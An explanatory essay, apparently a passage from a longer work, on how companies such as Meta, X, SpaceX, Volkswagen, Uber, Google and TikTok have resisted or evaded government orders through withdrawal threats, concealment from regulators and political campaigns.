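Australia was preparing a News Media Bargaining Code, a law that would make large platforms negotiate payments to news publishers. On 31 August 2020 Facebook warned that it would stop Australians from sharing news if the draft became law. *Facebook's Australian News Ban* (Bruns and Angus, 2021) shows that ministers and publishers doubted Facebook would do this. Australian officials pointed out that 39% of Australians used Facebook for general news, but those users could still have spent most of their time there on other things. Facebook said that news was a small part of what users saw and not a significant source of revenue, which meant that the company had little to lose by blocking it.

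Facebook carried out the threat on 18 February 2021. Bruns and Angus followed links to 39 leading Australian news sites and found that interactions with them on Australian Facebook pages fell almost to zero within hours. The web traffic company Chartbeat found that Facebook's share of visits to news sites from within Australia fell from over 10% to under 2% the same day (*When Australian media went dark on Facebook*). Visits by other routes did not make up for the loss, and total traffic fell by about 13% within Australia and about 30% from abroad, according to Axios' *News traffic in Australia drops after Facebook link-sharing ban* (2021). The ratings company Nielsen, using a different method, found 16.1% fewer sessions on news sites on the first day than on the previous six Thursdays (Mumbrella's *Consumption of news dropped immediately after Facebook's ban*).

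The block also removed pages that were not news, including those of the weather bureau, state emergency services, health departments giving out information about Covid-19, and Facebook itself. Former employees later said the company had done this on purpose to gain leverage, according to the BBC's *Facebook accused of deliberately disrupting Australia emergency services*. Facebook called it an honest mistake. It restored some of the pages quickly, which fits either explanation. Either way, people lost access to public information as well as news, which gave the government another reason to end the dispute soon.

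On 23 February the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, announced that Facebook had "re-friended Australia" and would negotiate with publishers in good faith (Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021)). In return, the government changed its bill to guarantee a platform a month's notice before applying the code to it. Frydenberg and Fletcher, the communications minister, added in their release that the code would apply only to the extent that a platform made news available. Facebook lifted the block on 26 February, days after imposing it.

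Both sides could say they had won. Parliament passed the code, and deals with Meta and Google brought publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year, according to *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help*. But the government never applied the code to either company, and Meta had shown that it could avoid the code by dropping news. In March 2024, Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals.

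Facebook had estimated that its links were worth A$407 million a year to Australian publishers. It had an interest in a high figure, and the estimate probably counts readers who would have found the articles anyway. But even if the links were worth half that, a permanent block might have cost publishers about as much as they received from both companies under the code. Facebook could hurt the industry the government was protecting while losing almost nothing itself.

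### Canada's longer block

Canada went ahead with its own law, the Online News Act, in 2023. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram that summer and has not restored it. Google threatened to do the same but instead agreed to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. The deal runs until 2029.

A year into Meta's block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Other social networks did not make up for the loss, and the outlets' total engagement on social media was down 43%. Of the local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 (about 30%) no longer were. Some may have stopped posting for other reasons, since Canadian local newspapers were already closing, but the block directly caused the drop in engagement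 on Facebook and Instagram.

The block did Meta little measurable harm. Researchers compared the Facebook posts of 987 Canadian news outlets with those of politicians, commentators and community groups from June to December 2023 and found no loss of engagement among Meta's users, according to Nieman Lab's *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada* (2024). People posted pictures of articles instead of links, which worked well enough to keep them on Facebook but sent no readers to the publishers. Parker, Park and colleagues found in *When Journalism is Turned Off* that six months into the block, about a third of Canadians still said they used Facebook or Instagram for political news.

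The illustrative calculation assumes that a government gets what it wanted if it holds out long enough. Canada has held out for more than three years without getting any money from Meta. The Act requires platforms to pay if they carry news, so a platform that stops carrying it owes nothing. If an order's value depends on the company staying, the company can defeat the order by leaving permanently, even if the government never gives in.

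Meta now hopes for a formal exemption. *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* (Shankar, 2026) reports that Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, said in November 2026 that news would "very likely" return through trade talks between Canada and the United States. *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) gives the proposed terms, which Politico got from an unnamed official. In exchange for the exemption, Meta would stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. The proposal was part of wider trade negotiations that Canada broke off in August, after it accused the White House of making last-minute demands that threatened Canadian sovereignty.

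The government has not confirmed any of this, and Curran has an interest in making a deal sound close. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) interpreted Curran's remarks as a pressure tactic, but also noted that Canada had already dropped its digital services tax the year before. In *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, the blogger howardalaw (2026) complained that Meta would get news back for free and could choose which publishers to pay for use in its AI products. On 2 December Unifor, which represents many Canadian media workers, asked the minister to refuse any deal worth less than Google's annual C$100 million (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

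If Canada does give way, the block will be only part of the reason, since three years without news on Facebook were not enough to change the law. Meta's prospects improved when the dispute became part of trade negotiations with the United States, Canada's largest customer, because Canada had far more at stake in those negotiations than news. Like Anglo-Iranian, Meta could wait until a more powerful government had its own reasons to support the company.

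### Australia's levy

Australia has tried to make withdrawal ineffective through a law called the News Bargaining Incentive, which its parliament passed on 20 August 2026 and which took effect a week later. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* says the law closes the loophole that let platforms escape the old code by withdrawing news.

The new law does this by charging for something else. Any company with a significant search or social media service and more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue owes 2.5% of that revenue, whether or not it carries news. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, explains how a company can reduce the bill:

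1. It must make deals with at least eight Australian news businesses.
2. A deal with a large publisher counts for 150% of what the company pays, and a deal with a small or medium-sized one for 200%.
3. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the bill.

A platform with A$1 billion in advertising revenue, for example, would owe A$25 million. It could cancel the whole charge by paying large publishers about A$16.7 million, or small ones A$12.5 million, as long as it spread the money widely enough. If it made no deals, the government would collect the charge and pass it on to news organisations. The charge applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News Bargaining Incentive*.

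Meta can still avoid the charge by leaving Australia, but it would lose all of its Australian advertising revenue to save a fortieth of it. The government has raised what Meta would lose each day by withdrawing, from almost nothing to a very large sum, so a threat to leave is hard to believe.

Meta has therefore turned to trade pressure in Australia too. In June 2026 it said that the levy, then planned at 2.25%, would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). The government raised the rate and passed the law anyway. The levy's design deals with a threat from Meta but not with one from Washington, and it will not be fully tested until the companies have paid or made their deals and the United States has decided how to react.

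### X and Starlink in Brazil

When Brazil's Supreme Federal Court clashed with Elon Musk's social network X, the court was willing to see the service shut off in Brazil before Musk was. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, one of the court's justices, ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X called the orders illegal censorship and refused. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. Brazilians could still use X, but the court now had nobody in the country to hold responsible.

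Moraes gave X a day to name a new representative. When it did not, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block X throughout Brazil, where it had over 20 million users. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the block. Five justices, including Moraes, upheld the suspension a few days later.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, to secure the fines that X owed. Starlink had more than 200,000 customers in Brazil, many of them in remote areas with few alternatives. It told the telecommunications regulator, which could revoke its licence to operate in Brazil, that it would not block X until the freeze was lifted. On 3 September, it said it would comply while it challenged the freeze in court.

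X held out a few weeks longer. On 13 September the court took 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, from the two companies' bank accounts to pay X's fines, and released the rest. X briefly became available again on 18 September after it changed how it routed its traffic. It said this was inadvertent, and Moraes threatened it with a further fine of 5 million reais a day. X then appointed a representative, blocked the user accounts as ordered and paid the remaining fines, about 28.6 million reais in all. Moraes let it return on 8 October.

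Most users could switch to a substitute at once. Bluesky, a similar network, gained more than two million users within days, most of them Brazilian. It didn't have the same people on it, so users did lose something, but Brazil could manage without X. X was losing one of its largest audiences to a competitor and might not have got all of it back. The freeze also let the court put pressure on a business that had more to lose in Brazil than X did.

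The outcome doesn't show whether the orders were right. Brazilian lawyers and politicians criticised Moraes for acting largely alone, for fining ordinary users and for making one company pay another's debts. But a foreign company that objected to an order on legal grounds could have stayed and complied while it appealed, which is roughly what Starlink ended up doing.

The United States later took up the argument. In July 2025 President Trump cited court orders against American social networks as one reason for a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, though his administration's chief complaint was the prosecution of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro. The administration also sanctioned Moraes, then lifted the sanctions that December. This pressure came long after X had complied, so it shows only that a similar dispute could now do Brazil more harm.

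### The threat to retire Dragon

Musk made his best-known threat against the United States, where SpaceX had no such rival. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel over a budget bill, Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that because of this statement SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. A few hours later, a stranger on X advised both men to cool off, and Musk answered that SpaceX would not decommission Dragon.

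Dragon was then the only American spacecraft that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner was supposed to be the alternative, but it had faults on its first crewed flight in 2024. NASA brought it back empty, and its two astronauts came home on a Dragon the following March. Russia's Soyuz could carry Americans, but using it meant depending on Russia. SpaceX was in a stronger position, as measured by *T*, than any other company here, because a domestic replacement was years away.

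The threat was still weak. Carrying it out would have broken SpaceX's crew contracts with NASA, worth about $5 billion. SpaceX also launched military satellites, and few defence officials would have kept relying on a supplier that had cut off another agency over a personal quarrel. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, publicly urged the president to seize the company under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Nobody in office took up the idea, but an actual shutdown would have made it much more attractive. Company heads sometimes make such threats and then withdraw them, as Sam Altman did in 2023 after suggesting that OpenAI might leave the European Union.

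Trump's threat was no easier to carry out. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that his administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts soon after the quarrel to see which it could cancel. Officials concluded that they could not end most of them because the work was vital to the Defense Department and NASA. This is unusually direct evidence of SpaceX's leverage, since the government had the legal means to cancel at least some contracts but its own staff advised against it.

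Musk's outburst gave officials a reason to look for other suppliers. The Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon staff contacted several of SpaceX's competitors in the following days to ask how soon their rockets and spacecraft would be ready. But the search did not produce a substitute. In November 2025 NASA cut its order for Starliner missions from six to four and said the next flight would carry only cargo.

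## Software and records that hid conduct from regulators

Other companies have used their software and computers to hide their conduct from officials, so that nobody had a reason to issue an order that the company would need to resist by threatening to withdraw a service. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that cheated on pollution tests. Uber kept inspectors from getting rides and cut off access to its office computers during raids. Google let its employees' chat messages delete automatically while the government was investigating it.

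### Volkswagen's emissions software

A carmaker cannot sell a model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that the car meets pollution limits. In the 2000s the EPA relied mainly on laboratory tests, many of which the carmakers ran themselves.

Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel engine in about 2006. One of them, James Liang, later pleaded guilty. According to his plea agreement, reproduced by Derechos, they soon realised the engine could not both satisfy customers and meet the stricter American emissions standards, so they decided to cheat on the test with software. The cars met the standards in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. These gases cause smog and damage people's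 lungs. American law calls such software a defeat device and bars the EPA from certifying a car that has one.

The cars passed their tests for about six years. Then the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, noticed discrepancies in European test data and commissioned a study from West Virginia University, according to JD Supra. Engineers put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The BMW generally met the emissions standard, while the Volkswagens exceeded it by 5 to 35 times. The engineers, who had a small grant and weren't looking for fraud, published their results in May 2014.

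Volkswagen kept the secret for more than a year after that. It blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The EPA and the California regulator then told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device; VW responds*.

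Volkswagen could not honestly explain the road test results without confessing. If it kept giving dishonest explanations, it risked losing sales of its new model year, because the regulators could refuse approval until they were satisfied. If they had needed to prove fraud in court before stopping any sales, the company could have disputed the measurements for years while it went on selling cars.

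In November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using similar software in larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The two groups of cars totaled about 590,000 in the United States. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, and accept an independent monitor, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. One of the felonies was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents as the investigation advanced. Volkswagen had already agreed to separate settlements worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars.

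The Justice Department also charged six Volkswagen executives and employees that January. Five were in Germany, which generally does not extradite its citizens to the United States. FBI agents had arrested the sixth, Oliver Schmidt, in Miami, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Liang, whom prosecutors had charged earlier, got 40 months. German courts took much longer. In 2023 a Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, a suspended sentence and a fine. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sent two to prison. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, began in September 2024 and stopped within weeks because of his health. He denies the charges.

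### Uber's tools against inspectors and raids

Uber started its ride-hailing service in many cities before it had permission. Inspectors trying to prove that it was operating illegally could order a ride and cite the driver. In March 2017 the New York Times reported, based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, that Uber had a tool called Greyball to prevent this. The app showed people Uber had identified as officials either fake cars or no cars, and they could not get a ride. Uber had used the tool in Boston, Paris and Las Vegas, and in countries including Australia, China, Italy and South Korea, according to the Benton Institute's *How Uber Used Secret Greyball Tool to Deceive Authorities Worldwide*.

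Greyball was part of a larger programme against people Uber believed were misusing its service. Uber said these included people who wanted to attack its drivers, competitors trying to disrupt the service, and opponents who helped officials with stings. Taxi drivers had assaulted Uber drivers in some cities, but a city inspector checking for permits didn't endanger anyone, so driver safety doesn't explain the use that caused the scandal. Days after the report, Uber conceded that it still used the software, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Admits Its “Greyball” Software is Still Being Used* (2017), and said that it would no longer allow employees to use it against regulators.

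Portland, Oregon, investigated Uber's Greyball tool most thoroughly. Uber began operating there without permits in December 2014 and used Greyball until the city approved its service in April 2015. In *Greyball Audit Report*, the city's transportation director, Treat (2017), described the tool as a way to deliberately evade local regulation. The investigation found that Uber had used it against 16 officials, Firstpost reported. Portland imposed no fines or other penalties, though its transportation officials recommended stricter enforcement, according to Fortune (2017). By then Uber had been operating legally in the city for more than two years.

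London's regulator was stricter and refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, partly because of how Uber had explained Greyball. Uber said it had never used the tool against officials in Britain. It kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a magistrate gave it a new 15-month licence after it had changed its management and practices. The US Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into Greyball, but no charges are publicly known. In a separate case, a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing federal regulators by hiding a theft of customer data.

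Uber also cut its offices' access to company servers when police or tax officials arrived to search the offices. Bloomberg described the practice in January 2018. In July 2022, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners found from leaked internal files that Uber had done this during raids in at least six countries. While police were in the Amsterdam office, the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wrote "Please hit the kill switch ASAP", according to Fortune (2022).

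Kalanick's spokesman said that the switch did not permanently delete any data and that Uber used it to protect intellectual property and customers' privacy. Many companies can lock their computers remotely, usually to guard against theft, and a search warrant for one office may not cover everything on a company's servers abroad. But Uber could have asked a court to limit the search. By cutting access, it decided for itself what the police could see. They had to seek the rest through slower legal requests, and might not have known what to ask for.

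Kalanick resigned in 2017 after several scandals, and Uber told the ICIJ that the "missteps" of that period led to lawsuits, investigations and the departure of senior executives. It is impossible to say how much Greyball or the raids contributed to these consequences.

### Google's deleted chats

Evidence against a company often comes from its own employees' messages, as it did in the Microsoft case. In September 2008 Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, advised employees in a memo to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics". The memo also announced a change to the company's internal chat system that turned history off by default for many chats. Google permanently deleted messages in those chats after 24 hours.

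Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, American law requires it to stop deleting messages that may be relevant. The US Department of Justice says this duty began in mid-2019 for the case about Google's search engine. Google told the government that it had put a legal hold in place, which "suspends auto-deletion". In practice, employees had to decide for themselves whether each chat was relevant and, if so, turn on its history to save it.

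The government learned of the 24-hour deletion through another lawsuit, which Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had brought against Google over its app store. In 2022 the plaintiffs in that case asked the judge to punish Google for losing chats. The Justice Department then asked Google for more information, and Google disclosed the deletion in January 2023. The next month Google began to keep the chats of employees under a legal hold by default, which it had evidently been able to do all along. It made the change seven days after the government said it would seek sanctions, according to government filings collected in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* by Edelman, an economist and longtime Google critic.

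Some surviving messages show employees avoiding a record. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, once asked in a group chat, "can we change the setting of this group to history off". Texas and other states sued Google over its advertising business, and their expert examined partial logs of messages. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that the expert estimated Google had lost at least 18,566 of 21,269 messages, or 87%. The expert worked for Google's opponents, and nobody can know how many of the lost messages mattered.

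Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs had lost nothing important, since they had received a huge number of emails, contracts and other documents (Edelman, in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*). That may be true of routine chats, but it is less convincing for sensitive ones. Google told employees in training that chat was better than email for sensitive conversations because the company did not retain the chats.

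Three federal judges criticised Google, but only one imposed a sanction on it. They were applying the same rule of civil procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The judge decides whether the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence that nobody can now replace.
2. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to make up for the harm, but no more.
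3. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may go further and tell the jury that it may or must assume the evidence was unfavourable.

James Donato, the judge in Epic's case, held a hearing on the chats and found that Google had intentionally failed to keep them. He told jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google. He also made the company pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for raising the matter. At the end of the trial he called Google's conduct a "frontal assault on the administration of justice" (Albarazi, 2023, *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends*). The jury found unanimously for Epic. Donato later wrote that trial testimony had also shown employees, including Pichai, wrongly claiming attorney-client privilege to keep messages secret (*In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*,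 N.D. Cal. 2024). The appeals court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Judge McKeown (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, 2025). Jurors also heard 45 witnesses and saw more than 300 documents, so the inference about the chats may have made little difference.

Judge Amit Mehta tried the government's search case against Google, and Judge Leonie Brinkema tried its advertising case, both without juries. Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to keep evidence from regulators and opponents in court. He was not surprised that the case lacked the kind of damaging messages seen in the Microsoft trial. He imposed no sanctions because he had already found Google liable on other evidence, and the sanctions the government wanted would not have changed that. But he warned that Google "may not be so lucky" in the next case. Brinkema wrote of a "systematic disregard of the evidentiary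 rules" and also saw no need for a sanction, because the government had won without one.

The judges' reasoning makes sense if a sanction is meant only to repair the damage to the other side's case, but it does little to deter companies from destroying evidence. A company that does so may win if the deletion stays secret, and it faces no added penalty if it is caught but would have lost anyway. The lost messages might also have mattered after the finding of liability. Mehta later let Google keep Chrome partly for lack of proof about what its contracts had caused, and private messages between executives might have contained such proof.

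### Who found out, and whether concealment paid

| | Volkswagen | Uber | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who exposed it | University engineers, then regulators | Employees and leaked files, through journalists | Opposing lawyers in a private lawsuit |
| Time before exposure | About six years of sales | More than two years after Greyball's use in Portland | About three and a half years after the duty to keep chats began |
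| Main consequences | $4.3 billion in US penalties, costly buybacks, prison sentences | No fine in Portland, temporary licensing trouble in London | A jury instruction and some legal costs |

A penalty's deterrent effect on concealment depends on the chance of exposure as well as the penalty's size. If a company gains *G* by hiding something, expects to be exposed with probability *p*, and would lose *F* if exposed, concealment is profitable on average whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *F*.

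Volkswagen almost certainly lost more than it gained. The $4.3 billion alone came to about $7,300 for each American car, more than a mass-market carmaker can expect to earn on one. Worldwide, the scandal cost the company over €30 billion. In 2018 German prosecutors put its economic benefit from some 10.7 million cars at €995 million, and took that sum plus a €5 million fine. On those figures, cheating would have paid only if the chance of getting caught was below about one in thirty. The prosecutors' estimate is only €93 a car and looks low, but even if the true benefit was five times as large, the chance had to be below one in six. Most of the deterrent came from the United States, where Volkswagen had sold about 5% of the cars.

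Portland imposed no penalty on Uber for Greyball, so Uber benefited from using it there however likely exposure was. Google's gain from deleting messages can't be calculated because it depends on what they contained. As of June 2025, Edelman still saw "no real penalty to date" for Google's handling of evidence.

Independent measurement worked against Volkswagen because anyone with the right instruments could buy or rent a car and test its exhaust without the company's help. A week after the EPA announced the violations, it told carmakers that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks, including tests in conditions they could not predict. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. A city could have checked on Uber similarly, by asking ordinary passengers to order rides and comparing what the app showed them with what it showed inspectors. Outside evaluators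 of AI companies need the same assurance that the product they test behaves as it does for customers.

Outsiders cannot examine a conversation after a company has deleted it. Before records like Google's chats are lost, a court or agency has to order the company to turn off automatic deletion for everyone under a legal hold and to prove that it has done so. Texas complained that Google had never audited whether its employees were following their instructions, and the state's expert found no one in the logs who had personally turned a chat's history on.

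## Turning users, voters and politicians against an order

Volkswagen, Uber and Google hid evidence so that officials would have no reason to act. Once a dispute is public, a company can try to make officials unwilling to act. It can get its customers to complain to their representatives, pay for a campaign, or meet someone who can overrule the officials in charge. East India Company shareholders sat in the Parliament that set the company's terms, and AI companies now spend heavily on American elections.

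American electricity holding companies tried to turn voters and politicians against a breakup law in 1935, but eventually lost. Congress passed a law against TikTok despite opposition from its users, but a president then declined to enforce it. Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, persuaded the federal government to settle mid-trial, but most of the states that had joined the lawsuit continued and won.

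### How a small investment controlled a power company

By the 1920s holding companies controlled most of America's private electricity supply. A holding company needed only enough voting shares in a power company to choose its directors, and it could raise most of the money for them from people who got no vote. Suppose a power company has $100 million of plant. Lenders and owners of preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend but usually carries no vote, have supplied $75 million of that, and voting shares make up the other $25 million. A pyramid of companies could then work like this:

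1. A holding company buys half of the voting shares for $12.5 million, which is enough for control in practice.
2. It raises that money in the same proportions, so its own voting shares are worth about $3.1 million. A second holding company buys half of them for about $1.6 million.
3. The second holding company does the same. Anyone who buys half of its voting shares, for about $195,000, controls the $100 million power company.

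The voting shares at the top earned very high returns in good years because everyone else received a fixed amount. Those fixed payments came first, so in bad years they could leave nothing for the top. After the 1929 crash, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into receivership or bankruptcy, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. By 1932 three groups controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the country.

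Holding companies also charged the power companies they controlled for management and engineering, and customers covered these charges through their bills. A state could regulate the local power company's rates, but it had little authority over a parent company in another state.

### The telegrams of 1935

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted Congress to break up the holding-company pyramids. His bill gave the job to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had begun regulating the financial markets the year before. Under the clause that the industry feared most, the SEC could dissolve a holding company that failed to show within five years that it served an efficient local function (Karst, 1986, *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)*). Opponents called this clause the "death sentence".

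Thousands of telegrams against the clause reached Congress, and supporters of the clause suspected that ordinary citizens had not sent them. Senator Hugo Black of Alabama led an inquiry that obtained the telegraph offices' records. According to the encyclopedia article *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*, more than 14,000 telegrams had come from only eleven places, and utility lobbyists had paid for nearly all of them and signed them with the names of people who knew nothing about the messages.

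The United Press Association's *Utility Companies* reported that the manager of a telegraph office in the small town of Warren, Pennsylvania, told the senators that a holding company's representative had written the telegrams, taken names from a city directory for 1,300 of them and paid to send them. According to Time's *THE CONGRESS*, a utility vice-president from Buffalo admitted signing telegrams for about thirty relatives and friends in his home town without asking them.

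The forgeries probably hurt honest opponents of the bill too, because after the inquiry members of Congress had reason to doubt every telegram. Many small investors owned holding company shares and had good reason to fear a forced breakup, and the companies could have openly asked them to write to Congress.

Black's methods were also open to criticism. *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018) describes how the committee issued sweeping subpoenas, gained access to tax returns, and obtained copies of millions of telegrams with the help of the Federal Communications Commission. Black denied that the commission had helped. The inquiry had by then become a general investigation of Roosevelt's opponents, and the press, Congress and the courts reacted against it. A government can expose a dishonest campaign without reading everybody's messages, and if it does read them, it gives the company a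 real grievance.

The campaign won some concessions. The House of Representatives voted against the death sentence, and the compromise Act that passed in August 1935 let a holding company keep more than one electricity system under certain conditions and allowed up to two layers of holding companies above a power company. But the SEC kept its power to break up the rest, and Congress made utility lobbyists register and disclose what they spent.

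### From refusing to register to the breakup

The industry then challenged the Act in court. HistoryNet reports that Wendell Willkie, who headed one of the largest holding companies and later ran for president against Roosevelt, vowed to fight on. The Act required holding companies to register with the SEC, and most of the large ones refused. They wanted an early test case on the whole Act while the Supreme Court was striking down other parts of Roosevelt's programme.

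The government's lawyers avoided that test by persuading the Supreme Court to consider only the duty to register and leave the rest of the Act for later. A national company can hardly argue that it should not have to tell a national regulator who owns it, and the Court upheld the requirement in 1938 in *Electric Bond & Share Co. v. SEC*. *Time* called the case a fight over "a harmless clause". But an unregistered holding company could not legally use the mail or interstate commerce for most of its business, so the ruling forced the companies to register, which put them under the SEC's supervision.

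The SEC also delayed the breakups and began by asking the companies for their own plans. In most of the plans, the companies interpreted the law in whatever way was easiest for them. The breakup clause did not reach the Supreme Court until 1946, by which time Roosevelt had appointed seven justices. The Court upheld the clause in two cases.

Karst counts more than 750 holding companies that were dissolved by 1952. That figure probably includes many subsidiaries, because only 216 holding companies were on the register in 1938. By 1958 there were 18. Many holding companies complied by giving the shares in their power companies to their own stockholders, as Standard Oil had done in 1911. Handing out shares did less harm here than it had in oil, because the law was meant to end remote control through layers of borrowed money, and thousands of scattered stockholders could not easily recreate that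 control.

The industry delayed the breakup by about ten years and softened its terms, but did not prevent it. It had money and political allies but very little technical leverage. Local companies ran the power stations and could keep running them under new owners, so nobody had to fear blackouts. The SEC was a permanent agency with a legal duty to complete the breakup, and it outlasted the campaign, Roosevelt and the war. *Requiem for the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Moeller, 1996) recounts that by 1995 the SEC itself was proposing repeal. Congress repealed the Act ten years later.

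### TikTok asks its users to call Congress

TikTok could reach its supporters much more cheaply than the power companies could. The video app had about 170 million American users and belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company. Many members of Congress feared that China's government could make ByteDance hand over Americans' data or change what the app's recommendation algorithm showed them. In March 2024 they introduced a bill that would make ByteDance sell TikTok or lose access to the American app stores and hosting companies the app relied on.

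On 7 March, the day a House committee was due to vote, TikTok showed many users a full-screen message that urged them to call Congress and helped them find their representative's number. So many people called, including schoolchildren, that some offices stopped answering their phones. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 six days later.

Supporters of the bill argued that the calls proved their point, since a Chinese-owned company had turned its users against Congress in a single morning. The bill had broad support before anyone called, so the appeal may not have lost TikTok many votes, but it did not win enough to stop the bill. Congress passed the final version in April, and President Biden signed it. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok, and the president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well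 under way.

TikTok did better with the public. In Pew Research Center surveys, support for a ban fell from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. TikTok also gained an ally in Donald Trump, who had tried to ban it as president in 2020 but came out against a ban in March 2024. He had recently met Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor whose firm owned part of ByteDance, though Trump said they had not discussed TikTok. He campaigned on saving the app and later credited it with helping him among young voters.

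### A shutdown, and a year without enforcement

TikTok and some of its users argued in court that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying mainly on the danger that China could collect data about Americans.

TikTok stopped working in the United States the next evening. Users saw a message that Trump, who would take office on the 20th, had indicated he would work on a solution. The outgoing Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Trump, and called the planned shutdown a stunt. But the shutdown also had a legal reason. Under the law, the app stores and hosting companies faced fines of up to $5,000 per user, in theory $850 billion in total, and they had no binding promise that a later government would not collect. Trump promised an order to protect them, and TikTok returned after about half a day with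 a message thanking him.

On his first day in office Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then repeatedly extended this period, although the law allowed only one extension. *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026* (Tokmakov, 2026) counts five executive orders on TikTok. Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had not broken the law by serving TikTok and that the government was giving up any claims against them.

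Trump's suspension of the law went well beyond the choice prosecutors always have about which cases to bring. Congress had passed the law by a large majority, and the Supreme Court had upheld it without dissent. A shutdown would have hurt millions of users while a sale was still possible, but Congress had already weighed that harm and set the terms for any delay.

ByteDance also needed China's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm, because in 2020 China had put such recommendation technology on a list of controlled exports. A deal was close in April 2025, but after Trump announced high tariffs on Chinese goods, ByteDance told the White House that China would no longer approve it. An American court could order the sale of TikTok's American assets, but the code and the engineers who understood it best were in China.

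### Who owns TikTok now

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the law's deadline. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over much of the American business. TechInformed gives the division of ownership that TikTok's chief executive described to employees:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, an American software company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
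| MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

The law treats an app as foreign-controlled if a company from a hostile country owns at least 20% of it, so ByteDance kept a stake just under that limit. The venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026). ByteDance keeps the intellectual property, which also satisfies China's export rules (Caixin Global, 2025).

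Those who think the law achieved its aim can point to a change of control. ByteDance is now a minority owner, and Americans hold most of the seven board seats. Oracle, which already hosted American users' data, is responsible for the security of the data and the algorithm, as TechSpot reports. The venture is supposed to retrain the algorithm on American data and decide what content to allow. If this works as described, China's government would find it much harder to get the data or influence what Americans see.

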